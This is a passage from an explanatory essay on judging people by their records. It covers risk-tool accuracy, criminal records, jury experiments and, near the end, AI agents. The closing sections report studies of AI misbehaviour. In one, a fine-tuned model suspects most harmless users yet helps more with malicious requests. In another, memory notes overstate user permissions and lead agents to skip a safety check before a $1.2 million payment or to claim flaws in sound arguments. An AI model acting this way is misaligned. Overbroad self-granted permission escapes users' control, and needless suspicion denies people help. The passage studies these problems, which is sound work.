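The result became a famous argument against such tools, but it depended partly on the recruits learning after each guess whether they had been right. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found that people did worse than the algorithms without this feedback, under conditions closer to those in a real court. The finding about the two-factor formula is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that most of the useful information in a criminal history is in the number of past convictions and the person's date of birth.

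Later validations usually report a different figure, called the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so a coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. The Public Safety Assessment, a short checklist that many American courts use before trial, scored about 0.65 when researchers tested it on defendants in Kentucky. PATTERN, which federal prisons use, has scored roughly 0.75 to 0.8. The invented refund flag scores 0.625. These tools rank people noticeably better than chance, but each still places many people who don't reoffend above people who do.

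An AUC is more informative than the share of correct predictions when the act is rare. In the kettle example, an agent that paid every claim would judge 95% of claims correctly without catching any cheats, so a fraud detector advertised as 95% accurate may detect no fraud. An agent that refused every flagged claim would judge only 92% correctly, because it would reject 475 honest customers to catch 150 cheats. Yet the flag is useful, since inspecting flagged kettles saved money.

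### Forecasting the rest of a life

Social scientists have also tested how well a detailed history can predict ordinary life events. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the best-known attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Interviewers had visited more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. Research teams received the earlier data and tried to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and material hardship, meaning that the household was struggling to pay for basics. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best of 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent lost a job.

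The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested 484 outcomes for the same families in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. For almost a third of the outcomes, the best model did no better than guessing the average.

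Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a simple formula that used only one earlier fact about the family, and for the median outcome the model improved on the formula by only 0.01. Household income was among the most predictable outcomes, but the winning model and the one-fact formula both scored 0.53. As Epstein would have expected, outcomes that combined several answers, such as a scale of eleven hardships, were more predictable, with a median score of 0.06 against 0.02 for the others. Both figures are low, so averaging helps but can't make up for a history that contains little relevant information.

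These forecasts looked six years ahead, from age 9 to age 15, and Cantrell and colleagues expect shorter forecasts to do better. An agent that handles refunds judges a customer's claim by her earlier claims, which are more recent and more similar to what it is judging. The low scores are stronger evidence against systems that rely on behavior from a much earlier and different part of a person's life, such as one that uses a tenant's behavior at school to predict whether she will pay rent.

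More data and newer models have helped less than one might expect. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some used government records on about six million people. The best model for those records identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of those it predicted would have a child did not. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories did slightly worse than older methods based on decision trees. Adding people to the training data beyond about 100,000 made little difference.

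A survey of fewer than 1,400 people predicted births at least as well as the government records did, mainly because it asked people whether they planned to have children. On a measure that combines the share of births a model identifies with the share of its predicted births that are correct, answers to that question alone scored 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the best survey model and 0.59 for the best model using the government records. This gives some support to having AI systems ask people before inferring, although a customer has more reason to lie about a refund than a survey respondent has to lie about wanting a child.

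Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance by simulating the luck involved in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. They found that even a model with all other information would score between about 0.86 and 0.96 on that measure. The best models scored well below that range, so better data might still help. No comparable estimate exists for fraud, where a person's choice may depend on a chance meeting or an unexpected bill.

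Language models have done better at predicting events in a person's life. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) described the lives of about 65,000 Germans in sentences and trained a 24-billion-parameter model to predict what came next. It predicted the kind of event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method. The gain was much larger when the model also had to predict the person's exact age at the event, which it did correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15% for XGBoost.

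That is real progress, but some of the events follow one another almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. The task is also to predict which event will happen and when, given that one will happen. An employer or a marketplace needs to know whether a particular kind of misconduct will happen at all. The events that Liu and colleagues used came from education, work, family and health. Better language models will probably extract more from records, especially about timing, but the evidence so far gives no reason to expect them to make a single dishonest act highly predictable.

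### How a criminal record fades

Of all the conditions in the previous section, age limits have the clearest evidence behind them. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, studied people in New York State whose first adult arrest came in 1980, when they were 16, 18 or 20. For each later year, they took everyone who had stayed out of trouble so far and calculated the share whom police arrested that year. This risk falls steeply at first and then levels off. They asked how many years passed before it matched the risk of arrest for all New Yorkers of the same age:

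| First arrest for | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

One rule for all crimes and ages would therefore be too strict for some people and too lenient for others. The risk of another arrest for a man arrested for burglary at 20 would fall to the average in a little over three years, so the seven-year limit in the Fair Credit Reporting Act would leave his arrest on background reports for almost four more years.

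But matching the general population is a fairly low standard, because that population includes people with long and recent records. When the two risks matched, the yearly risk of arrest was still about 10%. Among New Yorkers who had never been arrested, it was below 3% even at its peak. An employer choosing between an applicant with an old arrest and one with none will care more about how people with old arrests compare with people never arrested. Their risk gets closer to that group's over time but stays slightly higher.

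Blumstein and Nakamura therefore asked how long it takes for the two risks to become close enough. If an employer will accept a yearly risk up to five percentage points higher, someone first arrested at 18 needs about 4.8 years without another arrest after a property crime and 8 after a violent one. Five points is generous, since the risk for people with no arrests is below 3%. A stricter employer would have to wait longer, and statistics can't determine how much extra risk an employer should accept.

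Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway reached similar conclusions from groups of people whom researchers had followed since birth or childhood, which let them compare offenders directly with people who had no record. In Philadelphia, they found in 2006 that after six or seven years former offenders' risk was close to that of people with no record, but not quite as low. In Racine, Wisconsin, they found little difference after about seven years. Blumstein and Nakamura cite a much longer follow-up of felons in Essex County, New Jersey, in which only 3.3% of those who had stayed clean for ten years were convicted in the following ten.

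A bad record becomes less suspicious mostly because the person has since had chances to offend and didn't, rather than because time has passed. A cheat who makes false claims on a tenth of her purchases would have only a 1.5% chance of making forty purchases without a false claim (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). So forty such purchases after a flag are strong evidence that a customer isn't that sort of cheat, even if she made them all in one year. A flagged customer who left the site for seven years and came back yesterday has given the marketplace no such evidence. The same problem slightly weakens the New York figures, because a person in prison has few chances to be arrested again and can look reformed in the records.

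### What the record misses

Criminal files contain arrests and convictions, and a marketplace's files contain disputes and flags. Such records include something a person did only if somebody noticed it, attributed it to the right person and wrote it down. By contrast, Hartshorne and May measured cheating that the children believed was secret, and Thielmann's method estimates lies that nobody could catch.

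Some of the omissions result from how records are kept. Blumstein and Nakamura had only New York arrests, so a man who moved to New Jersey and kept stealing there counted as not having reoffended. They mention research in which roughly 10% of released prisoners were arrested in another state within three years. The data also left out people whose only arrests New York had sealed, and an employer's background check would presumably show no arrests for them. On the other hand, many people who had been arrested were never convicted, and some of them were innocent.

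Uneven attention is more harmful because it can make a record seem to predict behavior when it only predicts scrutiny. Suppose a group of 1,000 flagged customers makes 50 false claims in total, and so does a group of 1,000 unflagged customers. The marketplace inspects every claim from the first group and one in ten from the second, so its files show 50 frauds by flagged customers and about 5 by the others. An analyst who trusted the files would conclude that a flag makes fraud ten times as likely, although it makes no difference in this example. A system trained on those files would reproduce this error and might recommend even more inspections of flagged customers.

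The same problem affects the accuracy figures for recidivism tools, which usually count new arrests or convictions as reoffending. If police watch people with records more closely, a tool can correctly predict arrests while exaggerating how much more crime those people commit. How closely police watch people also differs by race and neighborhood. A clean record, too, may belong to an honest person or to someone skilled at avoiding notice. A marketplace can best address this by inspecting a random sample of claims, regardless of anyone's history, and using only that sample to estimate how informative a flag is. This costs some money and annoys some honest customers, but the marketplace has no other sound way to check its likelihood ratio.

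### Counting a record twice

Even a correct likelihood ratio gives the wrong answer if the agent counts the record twice, as when the refund agent applied the flag to a risk score that already included it and got 65% instead of 24%. This mistake is easy to spot when the agent is given a score, but much harder when the record determined which cases the agent sees. Suppose the marketplace pays unflagged customers automatically and sends only flagged claims to the agent. Of the 625 claims in its queue, 150 are fraudulent, so the base rate there is already 24%. Every customer in the queue has a flag, whether honest or not, so the flag's likelihood ratio there is 1 and the flag should not change the agent's estimate.

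If the marketplace also sends one in fifteen of the unflagged claims for comparison, the queue has 1,250 claims, of which about 173 (14%) are fraudulent. The flag appears on 150 of the fraudulent claims (87%) and 475 of the 1,077 honest ones (44%), so its likelihood ratio in this queue is about 2. An agent that used this ratio would correctly estimate a 24% chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, while one that used the sitewide ratio of 6 would estimate 49%. A developer can therefore measure the flag's value perfectly across the whole site and still program the agent to overrate it.

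Goode points out that the police tend to investigate people who already have records, which creates the same problem in a criminal trial. If detectives found a burglary suspect by searching a list of convicted burglars, his conviction helps explain why he is in court, so it should count for less as evidence of his guilt. A marketplace, unlike a jury, knows how each case arose. It can give its agent that information with the file, along with a base rate and a likelihood ratio calculated for that queue.

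## How jurors weigh a defendant's record

Unlike a marketplace's agent, which can be told how much weight to give a flag, jurors aren't told how much weight to give a conviction. The ban on propensity evidence rests largely on Justice Jackson's view in *Michelson* that they give it too much. Most experiments since the 1970s have found that a record makes a guilty verdict more likely, but that doesn't show that jurors give it more weight than they should.

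### What overweighting would look like

A juror overweighs a record if she lets it move her estimate of guilt further than its likelihood ratio warrants. Verdicts are a poor way to detect this. Suppose a juror will convict only if she is at least 90% sure of guilt, and the other evidence has made her 85% sure. She then learns of an old conviction whose correct likelihood ratio is 2. If she weighs it correctly, her odds double from 85/15 to 170/15, or about 92%, and she votes guilty. If all twelve jurors reason this way, the record changes the verdict from acquittal to conviction even though nobody overweighed it. If the other evidence had left them only 50% sure, the same record would have raised their estimate to 67% and changed no votes.

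Laudan and Allen (2011), in *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths*, object that most mock-jury research relies on cases in which the evidence is usually finely balanced. A defendant's record can tip many verdicts in such a case, but so would one more eyewitness, and nobody would conclude that jurors overrate eyewitnesses.

To show that jurors give a defendant's record too much weight, a researcher needs their estimates of guilt with and without the record. The researcher also needs the correct likelihood ratio, which is how much more common such a record is among guilty defendants than innocent ones. Police look for suspects among people with records, so innocent defendants often have one too. If 80% of guilty defendants and 60% of innocent ones had some conviction (all figures here are invented), the ratio would be only 1.3. If 30% of the guilty and 10% of the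 innocent had a recent conviction for the same crime, the ratio for that would be 3. Real figures are very hard to get because, as Laudan and Allen point out, researchers have no good measure of guilt apart from the trial itself.

### Mock jurors and their instructions

Judges tell jurors to use convictions admitted under Rule 609 only to decide whether a defendant's testimony is truthful, not as evidence that he committed the crime. Researchers can test whether jurors follow this instruction, because if they do, a perjury conviction should hurt a defendant more than any other kind of conviction.

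Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, tested this on 160 adults whom they approached in laundromats, supermarkets, airports and similar places around Boston. Each read a two-page summary of a trial for car theft or murder. Some summaries mentioned no record. The others mentioned one earlier conviction, along with a shortened version of the instruction that Massachusetts judges gave. The share who voted to convict was:

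| Earlier conviction | Car theft trial | Murder trial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 35% | 50% | 42.5% |
| Different crime | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |
| Perjury | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Same crime | 80% | 70% | 75% |

A conviction for the same crime hurt the defendant's case more than one for perjury. No kind of conviction significantly changed how believable people found him. On average, they rated his credibility between 3 and 4 out of 10 whatever his record, compared with more than 7 for the other witnesses, so he had little credibility to lose. Of the people who had read about a conviction, 56% said it made him more likely to be guilty, although they had been instructed not to use it that way.

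Only 20 people read each version, so one vote shifts a figure in the separate-trial columns by five percentage points. Oddly, in the murder column, a conviction for car theft seems to have helped the defendant, perhaps because readers thought the prosecutor was short of good evidence. But the main result has held up. Bellin (2018), in *The Silence Penalty*, ran a mock trial with 400 people, who convicted 82% of the time when the defendant had committed a similar crime before and 73% when he had committed a different one involving dishonesty.

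Wissler and Saks couldn't tell whether the judge's instruction had any effect, because everyone who read about a conviction also read it. Edith Greene and Mary Dodge tested this in 1995 by mailing versions of a bank robbery trial to 105 Colorado residents who had been called for jury service. Only half of the versions included the instruction, and it made no difference. According to Bellin, 40% of those who read about an earlier burglary conviction voted to convict, compared with 17% of those who read nothing about a record.

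Greene and Dodge based their materials on *Dowling*, so some participants read that another jury had acquitted the defendant of an earlier break-in. They were less likely to convict than those who read of a conviction. This counts in jurors' favor, since they didn't treat an accusation as a proven crime.

Laudan and Allen call the results of such experiments contradictory, and list several that found little or no effect. Bellin checked the four contrary studies and found that three didn't involve criminal records, but tested whether jurors could disregard wiretapped conversations. In the fourth, from London, one defendant in a rape trial let slip that the other had an earlier rape conviction, and jurors may not have believed him. So the experiments agree more than Laudan and Allen suggest on whether a record makes conviction more likely, but this doesn't answer their objection about balanced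 cases.

### Similar, old and different offenses

Sally Lloyd-Bostock, a researcher at Oxford, varied the record in more detail. In a study published in 2000, more than 200 mock jurors heard either nothing about the defendant's record, that he had no convictions, or that he had a recent or old conviction for a similar or different offense. She then ran a closely matched study with 222 magistrates, the volunteers who decide most minor criminal cases in England and Wales. The Law Commission's *Evidence of Bad Character in Criminal Proceedings* (2001) describes this second study. The magistrates watched a filmed trial for handling stolen goods or indecent assault, in which a "recent" conviction was 15 months old and an "old" one was five years old. They then gave a verdict and estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The magistrates' figures below are from before they discussed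 the case.

| What they heard | Jurors who convicted | Magistrates who convicted | Magistrates' average estimate of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent, similar conviction | 22.9% | 21.4% | 60.9% |
| Old, similar conviction | 5.6% | 23.1% | 65.5% |
| Recent, different conviction | 2.9% | 11.1% | 37.4% |
| Old, different conviction | 2.8% | 24.2% | 56.0% |
| No convictions | 16.7% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
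| Nothing | 22.2% | 17.2% | 41.6% |

The figures in the verdict columns vary erratically because the groups were small. The jurors' percentages are consistent with groups of about 35 people, with eight convicting in the group told of a recent, similar crime, eight in the group told nothing about a record, and one in the group told of a recent, different crime.

The estimates are more informative. A recent, similar conviction raised the magistrates' average from 41.6% to 60.9%, which implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.2 if we treat the average as one person's opinion. Laudan and Allen also quote 51% and 66% from the jury study, which look like average estimates rather than shares of votes. If so, the jurors' implied ratio was about 1.8. On the invented figures above, a ratio of 2 would be too high for a conviction of any kind and too low for a recent conviction for the same crime. The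 estimates therefore can't settle whether anyone gave the record too much weight, but they do show that, on average, neither group treated one conviction as close to proof.

The magistrates' average estimate rose by 19 points, but the share who convicted rose by only four. Most magistrates were too far from certainty for the record to change their vote. In Wissler and Saks's car theft trial, where the evidence was more evenly balanced, the same kind of information more than doubled convictions.

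The magistrates apparently erred in holding an old, similar conviction against the defendant at least as much as a recent one, since an older record usually predicts less. Although 79% of those told about a conviction said it hadn't helped them reach a verdict at all, the Law Commission concluded that the effects were "not large" but consistent. It also concluded that relaxing the rules would be no safer for magistrates than for juries.

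### Reading other evidence through the record

A juror might give the record a sensible weight and still go wrong by letting it change how they read the other evidence. Cowley and Colyer, in *Asymmetries in prior conviction reasoning*, tested this with a child abuse case in which the victim's bruises pointed to a left-handed attacker. People who knew of an earlier conviction treated the defendant's left-handedness as a sign of guilt and thought of fewer innocent explanations, while people who didn't know of one gave the left-handedness no extra weight.

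The match between the bruises and the defendant's left hand is equally informative whether or not he has a record, so at least one group of jurors misjudged it. Surprisingly, the jurors who knew of no record probably made the mistake, since they ignored a relevant clue. But failing to think of innocent explanations is a real danger, and a researcher would miss it by asking jurors only how much weight they gave the conviction.

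In a pilot study with 54 people, Cowley and Colyer found that a second conviction raised ratings of guilt by less than the first had. They take this as evidence against the idea that jurors add up the weight of each conviction. A careful reasoner would also give the second conviction less weight, because a second abuse conviction mostly repeats what the first revealed about the defendant.

A clean record seems to help a defendant less than a bad one hurts him. In two experiments described in *How jurors use and misuse character evidence* (2004), witnesses who praised the defendant's character had no effect on mock jurors' judgments of guilt. When the prosecutor cross-examined those witnesses, as happened in *Michelson*, calling them hurt the defendant.

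### Sevier's experiments

The strongest recent evidence in jurors' favor comes from *Legitimizing Character Evidence* (Sevier, 2019), which reports three experiments with more than 1,200 participants. Participants paid attention to propensity evidence but gave it significantly less weight than most other evidence in the trial. They considered how often the defendant had behaved that way, over how long, and how closely the earlier acts resembled the alleged one. Past acts are more predictive when they are frequent and similar to the alleged act, so participants were adjusting in the right direction. They also thought trials were fairer when the jury heard such evidence, and Sevier argues that lawmakers should consider lifting the ban on it.

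These results are evidence against the idea that jurors ignore everything else once they hear of one old crime, but they don't show that jurors gave the crime the correct weight. A juror might treat a DNA match as multiplying the odds of guilt by a million and an old theft as multiplying them by only 20, and 20 could still be ten times too much. Evidence that the public finds a procedure fair also doesn't show that it convicts the right people.

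All these experiments are limited because their participants know that nobody will go to prison. Wissler and Saks also acknowledge that one sentence about a conviction stands out more in a two-page summary than it would after a week of testimony. Many participants vote alone, and research on whether discussion helps is mixed. Cowley and Colyer mention a child abuse experiment in which fewer jurors voted guilty after deliberating, and another in which groups used the record as evidence of guilt in their discussions. In Lloyd-Bostock's study, magistrates' estimates hardly changed after they discussed the case in groups of three.

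### Records in real trials

The best data on real juries come from the National Center for State Courts, which collected questionnaires from judges and jurors in 358 felony trials in four American cities and counties in 2000 and 2001. Juries convicted 76% of the defendants who had a criminal record and 56% of those who didn't. Most of the juries that convicted someone with a record had never been told about it.

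Telling jurors about a defendant's record seemed to make almost no difference. Among defendants with a record who testified, juries convicted 77.8% when they knew about the record and 76.6% when they didn't. Among those who didn't testify, the figures were 72.7% and 71.4%. Laudan and Allen conclude that hiding records is largely futile, and suggest two explanations that could both be true. Police and prosecutors may build stronger cases against people with records, and jurors may infer who has a record because defendants with a clean past usually make sure the jury knows. If jurors take silence about the past as a sign of a record, hiding convictions leaves them to imagine those convictions, which hurts defendants whose real ones are milder than jurors imagine.

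Some evidence suggests that jurors who aren't told about a defendant's record make assumptions about it. Among defendants with no record, juries convicted 41% of those who testified and 70% of those who didn't. Jurors may have taken silence as a sign of a criminal past or of guilt, or guilty defendants may have been less willing to testify. Lloyd-Bostock told some magistrates nothing about the defendant's record, and 69% of them assumed that the defendant had at least one conviction. *Evidence Law's Blind Spots* (Macleod, 2023) reports preregistered experiments with 1,131 people, which confirmed that mock jurors fill in missing information of this kind. When they knew that a defendant had a conviction but not what it was for, their guesses about his guilt depended partly on his race.

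But jurors who suspect a record don't necessarily react as if they knew of one. The magistrates who had heard nothing about the defendant's record mostly assumed he had a conviction, yet they put the chance of guilt 19 points lower than those who had heard of a recent conviction for a similar crime. Their estimate almost matched that of magistrates who had heard he had no convictions. So hiding a conviction protected the defendant in that experiment, at least when it was for the kind of crime he was charged with.

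The nearly equal conviction rates in real trials are also weaker evidence than they look. The jury learned of a silent defendant's record in only 12 of 137 cases, so one different verdict would have moved the 72.7% by about eight points. And the records that juries heard about may have been the less damaging ones, because judges are supposed to exclude especially prejudicial convictions and lawyers tend to keep a client from testifying if his record would look terrible.

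*The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense* (Colb, 2009) summarizes a 2009 study of the same trials by Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans, which took the strength of the other evidence into account. When jurors rated the evidence as neither very strong nor very weak, knowing about the record made them significantly more likely to convict. In very strong or very weak cases, a record is unlikely to change the verdict, which helps explain why the overall rates look so similar. As in the mock trials, jurors who knew of the record didn't find the defendant less believable.

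### A lower bar for people with records

Eisenberg and Hans concluded that a defendant's record leads jurors to require less proof. A juror can settle for less proof without changing her estimate of guilt, so this isn't overweighting the record. The legal scholar Richard Lempert, whom Wissler and Saks cite, suggested in 1977 that jurors would regret convicting an innocent person less if that person was already a felon. Laudan and Allen think a lower standard of proof for repeat offenders may be reasonable, since wrongly freeing one could do more harm. American law, however, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt whatever the defendant has done before.

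Researchers can't easily tell from real trials whether a defendant's record lowers jurors' standard of proof or raises their estimate of guilt, because both produce extra convictions in middling cases. Lloyd-Bostock's magistrates seem to have raised their estimates without lowering their standard, since so few of them convicted. Researchers could test this directly by comparing the verdicts of jurors who are equally sure of guilt, only some of whom know of a record.

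Jackson was therefore right that jurors hold a record against a defendant, and in the experiments, instructions did little to stop them. The experiments haven't shown that jurors give a record too much weight, and Sevier's results are some reason to doubt that they usually do. The case for keeping records from human decision-makers is strongest when the other evidence is inconclusive, because a record is then most likely to decide the verdict, whether or not jurors weigh it well.

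## How AI agents weigh a person's history

Researchers can rerun a test of an AI model as often as they like with a person's record removed, which they can't do with a real trial. They can also change what the model has read about people beforehand. The experiments so far suggest that models make the errors people fear jurors make, as well as some that jurors probably wouldn't. One model relied on criminal records that predicted nothing. Another sent more money to a player who had exploited others ten times than to a player it knew nothing about.

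### Arrests that predicted nothing

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, judged which defendants in a sentencing study were most likely to reoffend. Its scores correlated more strongly with past arrests and convictions than with any other information about the defendants, and it tended to mention them first in its one-sentence explanations. But the study also had data on who went on to reoffend, and past arrests and convictions didn't predict it. The model's predictions added nothing to what the other data already explained.

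A record that predicts nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so giving it any weight is a mistake. But the model's assumption was reasonable, because criminal history usually does predict reoffending and the model had only the files, which didn't show that these defendants were an exception. A more capable model or a person could easily make the same mistake. A developer therefore can't assume that what a model has learned about records in general applies to the people its agent will judge.

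### Teaching a model what to expect of people

A model also starts with some expectation of how people behave, which works like the base rate in the kettle example. If it expects 20% of claims to be fraudulent on a site where only 5% are, it will overestimate fraud even if it gives the flag the right weight. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested whether a model picks up such expectations from what it reads about the users of AI assistants.

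Kumar and colleagues took 1,625 ordinary uses of AI from public reports and had a model write news articles, research papers, forum threads and similar texts about them. Each text came in four versions, which described the same task but gave the users different motives. In one version, researchers use AI to review the literature so that the public can benefit from the findings. In another, they use it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the third, people pursue their own legitimate goals, and in the fourth, they just want to finish the task. The team then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on about 12,000 texts of each version. They call the copy trained on texts about helpful users prosocial and the copy trained on texts about exploitative users antisocial.

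The copies then played a trust game. The model receives $10 and decides how much of it to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player chooses how much to return, so sending money pays only if the player returns more than a third of what arrives. In some rounds, the model first saw a record of how the player had treated earlier partners. In others, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player still kept the rest. The average amounts sent were:

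| Who decides the return, and their record | Original model | Antisocial model |
|---|---|---|
| Person, no record | $1.54 | $3.47 |
| Person, ten generous exchanges | $6.21 | $7.26 |
| Person, ten exploitative exchanges | $3.93 | $0.08 |
| Device, ten generous exchanges | $5.13 | $8.98 |
| Device, ten exploitative exchanges | $3.64 | $7.19 |

The antisocial model sent 8 cents to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 to a device with the same record. Sending the person so little is sensible, since someone who has exploited ten partners will probably exploit the next one. Sending the device $7.19 is harder to defend, because ten poor returns in a row are a bad sign about a device too. The model behaved as if the poor returns came from the person's character but were only bad luck with the device.

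The original model, without this extra training, treated people and devices much alike. It erred by sending more than twice as much to a known exploiter as to a stranger. Perhaps seeing any record at all made it more willing to take part, but a marketplace would not want an agent that trusts a customer more because she has a history of fraud.

Longer records also caused problems. After three exploitative exchanges, both the prosocial and the antisocial model sent nothing. After ten, the antisocial model sent almost nothing, but the prosocial model sent $4.30. Seven more exploitative exchanges are no reason to trust someone, so a developer who tested an agent only on short records could miss this error.

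The models' forecasts were also a poor guide to their behavior. When Kumar and colleagues asked the original model how much a stranger would return if it sent the full $10, its average estimate was $11.30, but it sent only $1.54. Risk aversion could explain some of that gap, but the result means that an agent can report a sensible probability of fraud and still make a decision that doesn't follow from it.

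Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with OLMo, an American model. After antisocial training, OLMo also sent more to a device than to a person with the same exploitative record ($3.50 against $1.50), but the gap was smaller than Qwen's. The antisocial copy of Qwen sent more to the badly behaved device than the prosocial copy did, but the reverse was true of OLMo. Antisocial training also made OLMo less generous to strangers than the original model, whereas it had made Qwen more generous. Both models therefore became more suspicious of people with bad records, but the training didn't change their general trust in a consistent way.

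### Suspicion of ordinary requests

The same models then judged requests to an AI assistant. Each of 300 tasks came in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Some requests came with five earlier ones from the same fictional user. For example, a college instructor might earlier have asked for a lesson outline that helped students with different levels of preparation, or for one that gave her own class an unfair advantage over others.

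Without any user history, the antisocial model inferred bad intent from 78% of the harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. It inferred bad intent from 99% of the ambiguous requests, whatever the user had requested before. Compared with a helpful history, an exploitative one raised the rate for ambiguous requests by nine percentage points in the original model and by 26 to 29 points in the other three trained copies.

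An estimate of 99% should change only slightly with new evidence, so the lack of movement there isn't surprising. But the antisocial model's estimates moved just as little for neutral requests, staying between 85% and 95% whatever the history, so a user could not earn its trust by behaving well. If the model started at 90% and then saw a good history that was six times more common among well-meaning users, its odds should fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%.

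The model treated nearly everybody with suspicion, but this didn't make it safer. Kumar and colleagues scored its help from 0 for a refusal to 1 for direct assistance. On malicious requests it scored 0.27, higher than any of the other models and well above the original model's 0.03. It helped more with these requests when the user had an exploitative history. On harmless requests it scored 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the original.

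People who use ordinary assistants may worry more that one bad request will lead to refusals of harmless ones later. The evidence from models without antisocial training is fairly reassuring. Kumar and colleagues also trained two control models on stories of good and bad luck that had nothing to do with users' motives. These models usually judged an exploitative history to be ill-intentioned, but they read bad intent into only 1% or 2% of the neutral requests that followed. The original model declined almost no ambiguous requests without a history, and an exploitative history raised its refusal rate by about nine percentage points. A history should matter most when a request is ambiguous, though the experiment can't show whether nine points is the right amount.

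It is unclear whether ordinary training could produce a model as suspicious as the antisocial one. When exploitative descriptions made up just 1% of the extra training text, the model endorsed claims that most users are exploitative 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. AI companies publish reports on fraud and other misuse of their products, and later models will probably be trained on them. But Kumar and colleagues surveyed five leading commercial models, and all five gave legitimate self-interest as the most common motive for using AI. The games and users were simulated, so these experiments don't establish how often real people meet a model that distrusts them.

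### Notes that go further than the conversation

Agents with persistent memory often write their own notes. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how those notes affect later decisions. A scripted user gave an agent a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note.

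In a new session, the agent received the note and a higher-stakes task in which a simple check would have revealed a problem. In one case, it sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified. Without memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task.

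An AI judge compared 599 of these notes with what the user had said, using a five-level scale that ran from permission to do one thing once to blanket permission to take steps that affect other people and can't be undone. The judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. One note recorded that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", when the user had only been impatient about a clean-up.

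Liang and colleagues studied preferences, permissions and working procedures, not distrust, and all the users in their experiments were harmless. But their results suggest how notes on a person's character could go wrong. After a dispute, a refund agent might write "customer sends misleading photos" when the only evidence was one photograph that didn't match her description. In writing the note, it would infer a trait from a single act, and at the next dispute it would treat that trait as an established fact. The assistant whose user claimed to be a nurse, a locksmith and a pharmacist could likewise write "lies about her job" and lose the detail that would have led it to ask whether she shares the account.

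Another of their experiments is closer to a judgment about a person. Users described a setback, such as a failed exam, and blamed it on people who had reassured them when they needed correction. Most of the resulting notes included a rule about how to evaluate the user's work. When the same users later submitted sound arguments, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of them, up from about 1% without the note. Four of the five Claude models tested claimed to find flaws in nearly half or more. The note changed how the models read the arguments, even though the arguments were just as good as before. Similarly, a conviction made Cowley and Colyer's mock jurors see a defendant's left-handedness as a sign of guilt.

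Giving agents the original conversation instead of a note reduces unsafe actions but doesn't eliminate them. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases when they read raw transcripts. On tasks with a single decision, notes led to unsafe actions 4 to 20 times as often as transcripts did, but the gap was much smaller on tasks with a batch of decisions. So a marketplace has some reason to store what happened, with the date and the dispute it came from, instead of the agent's summary of the customer.

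Checking the notes for overbroad wording wouldn't be enough, because how broad a note was didn't consistently predict how unsafely the agent behaved. The figures may be higher than a typical user would see, since Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose harm and tested mostly Claude models.

### Judging character from conversation

A model that has read months of someone's messages may still judge her character poorly. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models estimated how each person would answer a ten-question personality test. The highest correlation between the estimates and the people's own answers was 0.27, which leaves 93% of the variation unexplained, and some correlations were negative.

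The errors were hard to spot because, on nearly every question, GPT-4o-mini's estimates barely changed from one run to the next. A developer who checked only for consistency would have concluded that the model was measuring something real about each person. GPT-4o-mini did better with a medium-length extract than with a very short one, but the full interview didn't raise the correlations any further.

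A ten-question test is a rough measure of personality, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure honesty. Current models are also much more capable than the ones they used. Their study therefore doesn't establish how well today's models would recognize a dishonest customer, but it shows that a model can judge a person consistently and still be wrong.

The numbers are higher for famous people. A 2024 study by Cao and Kosinski, described in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026), asked a version of ChatGPT to rate the personalities of 226 public figures. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.76 to 0.87. But the model had presumably read a great deal about these public figures, so it could match people's ratings by knowing their reputations. A customer asking for a refund has no such public reputation for a model to learn.

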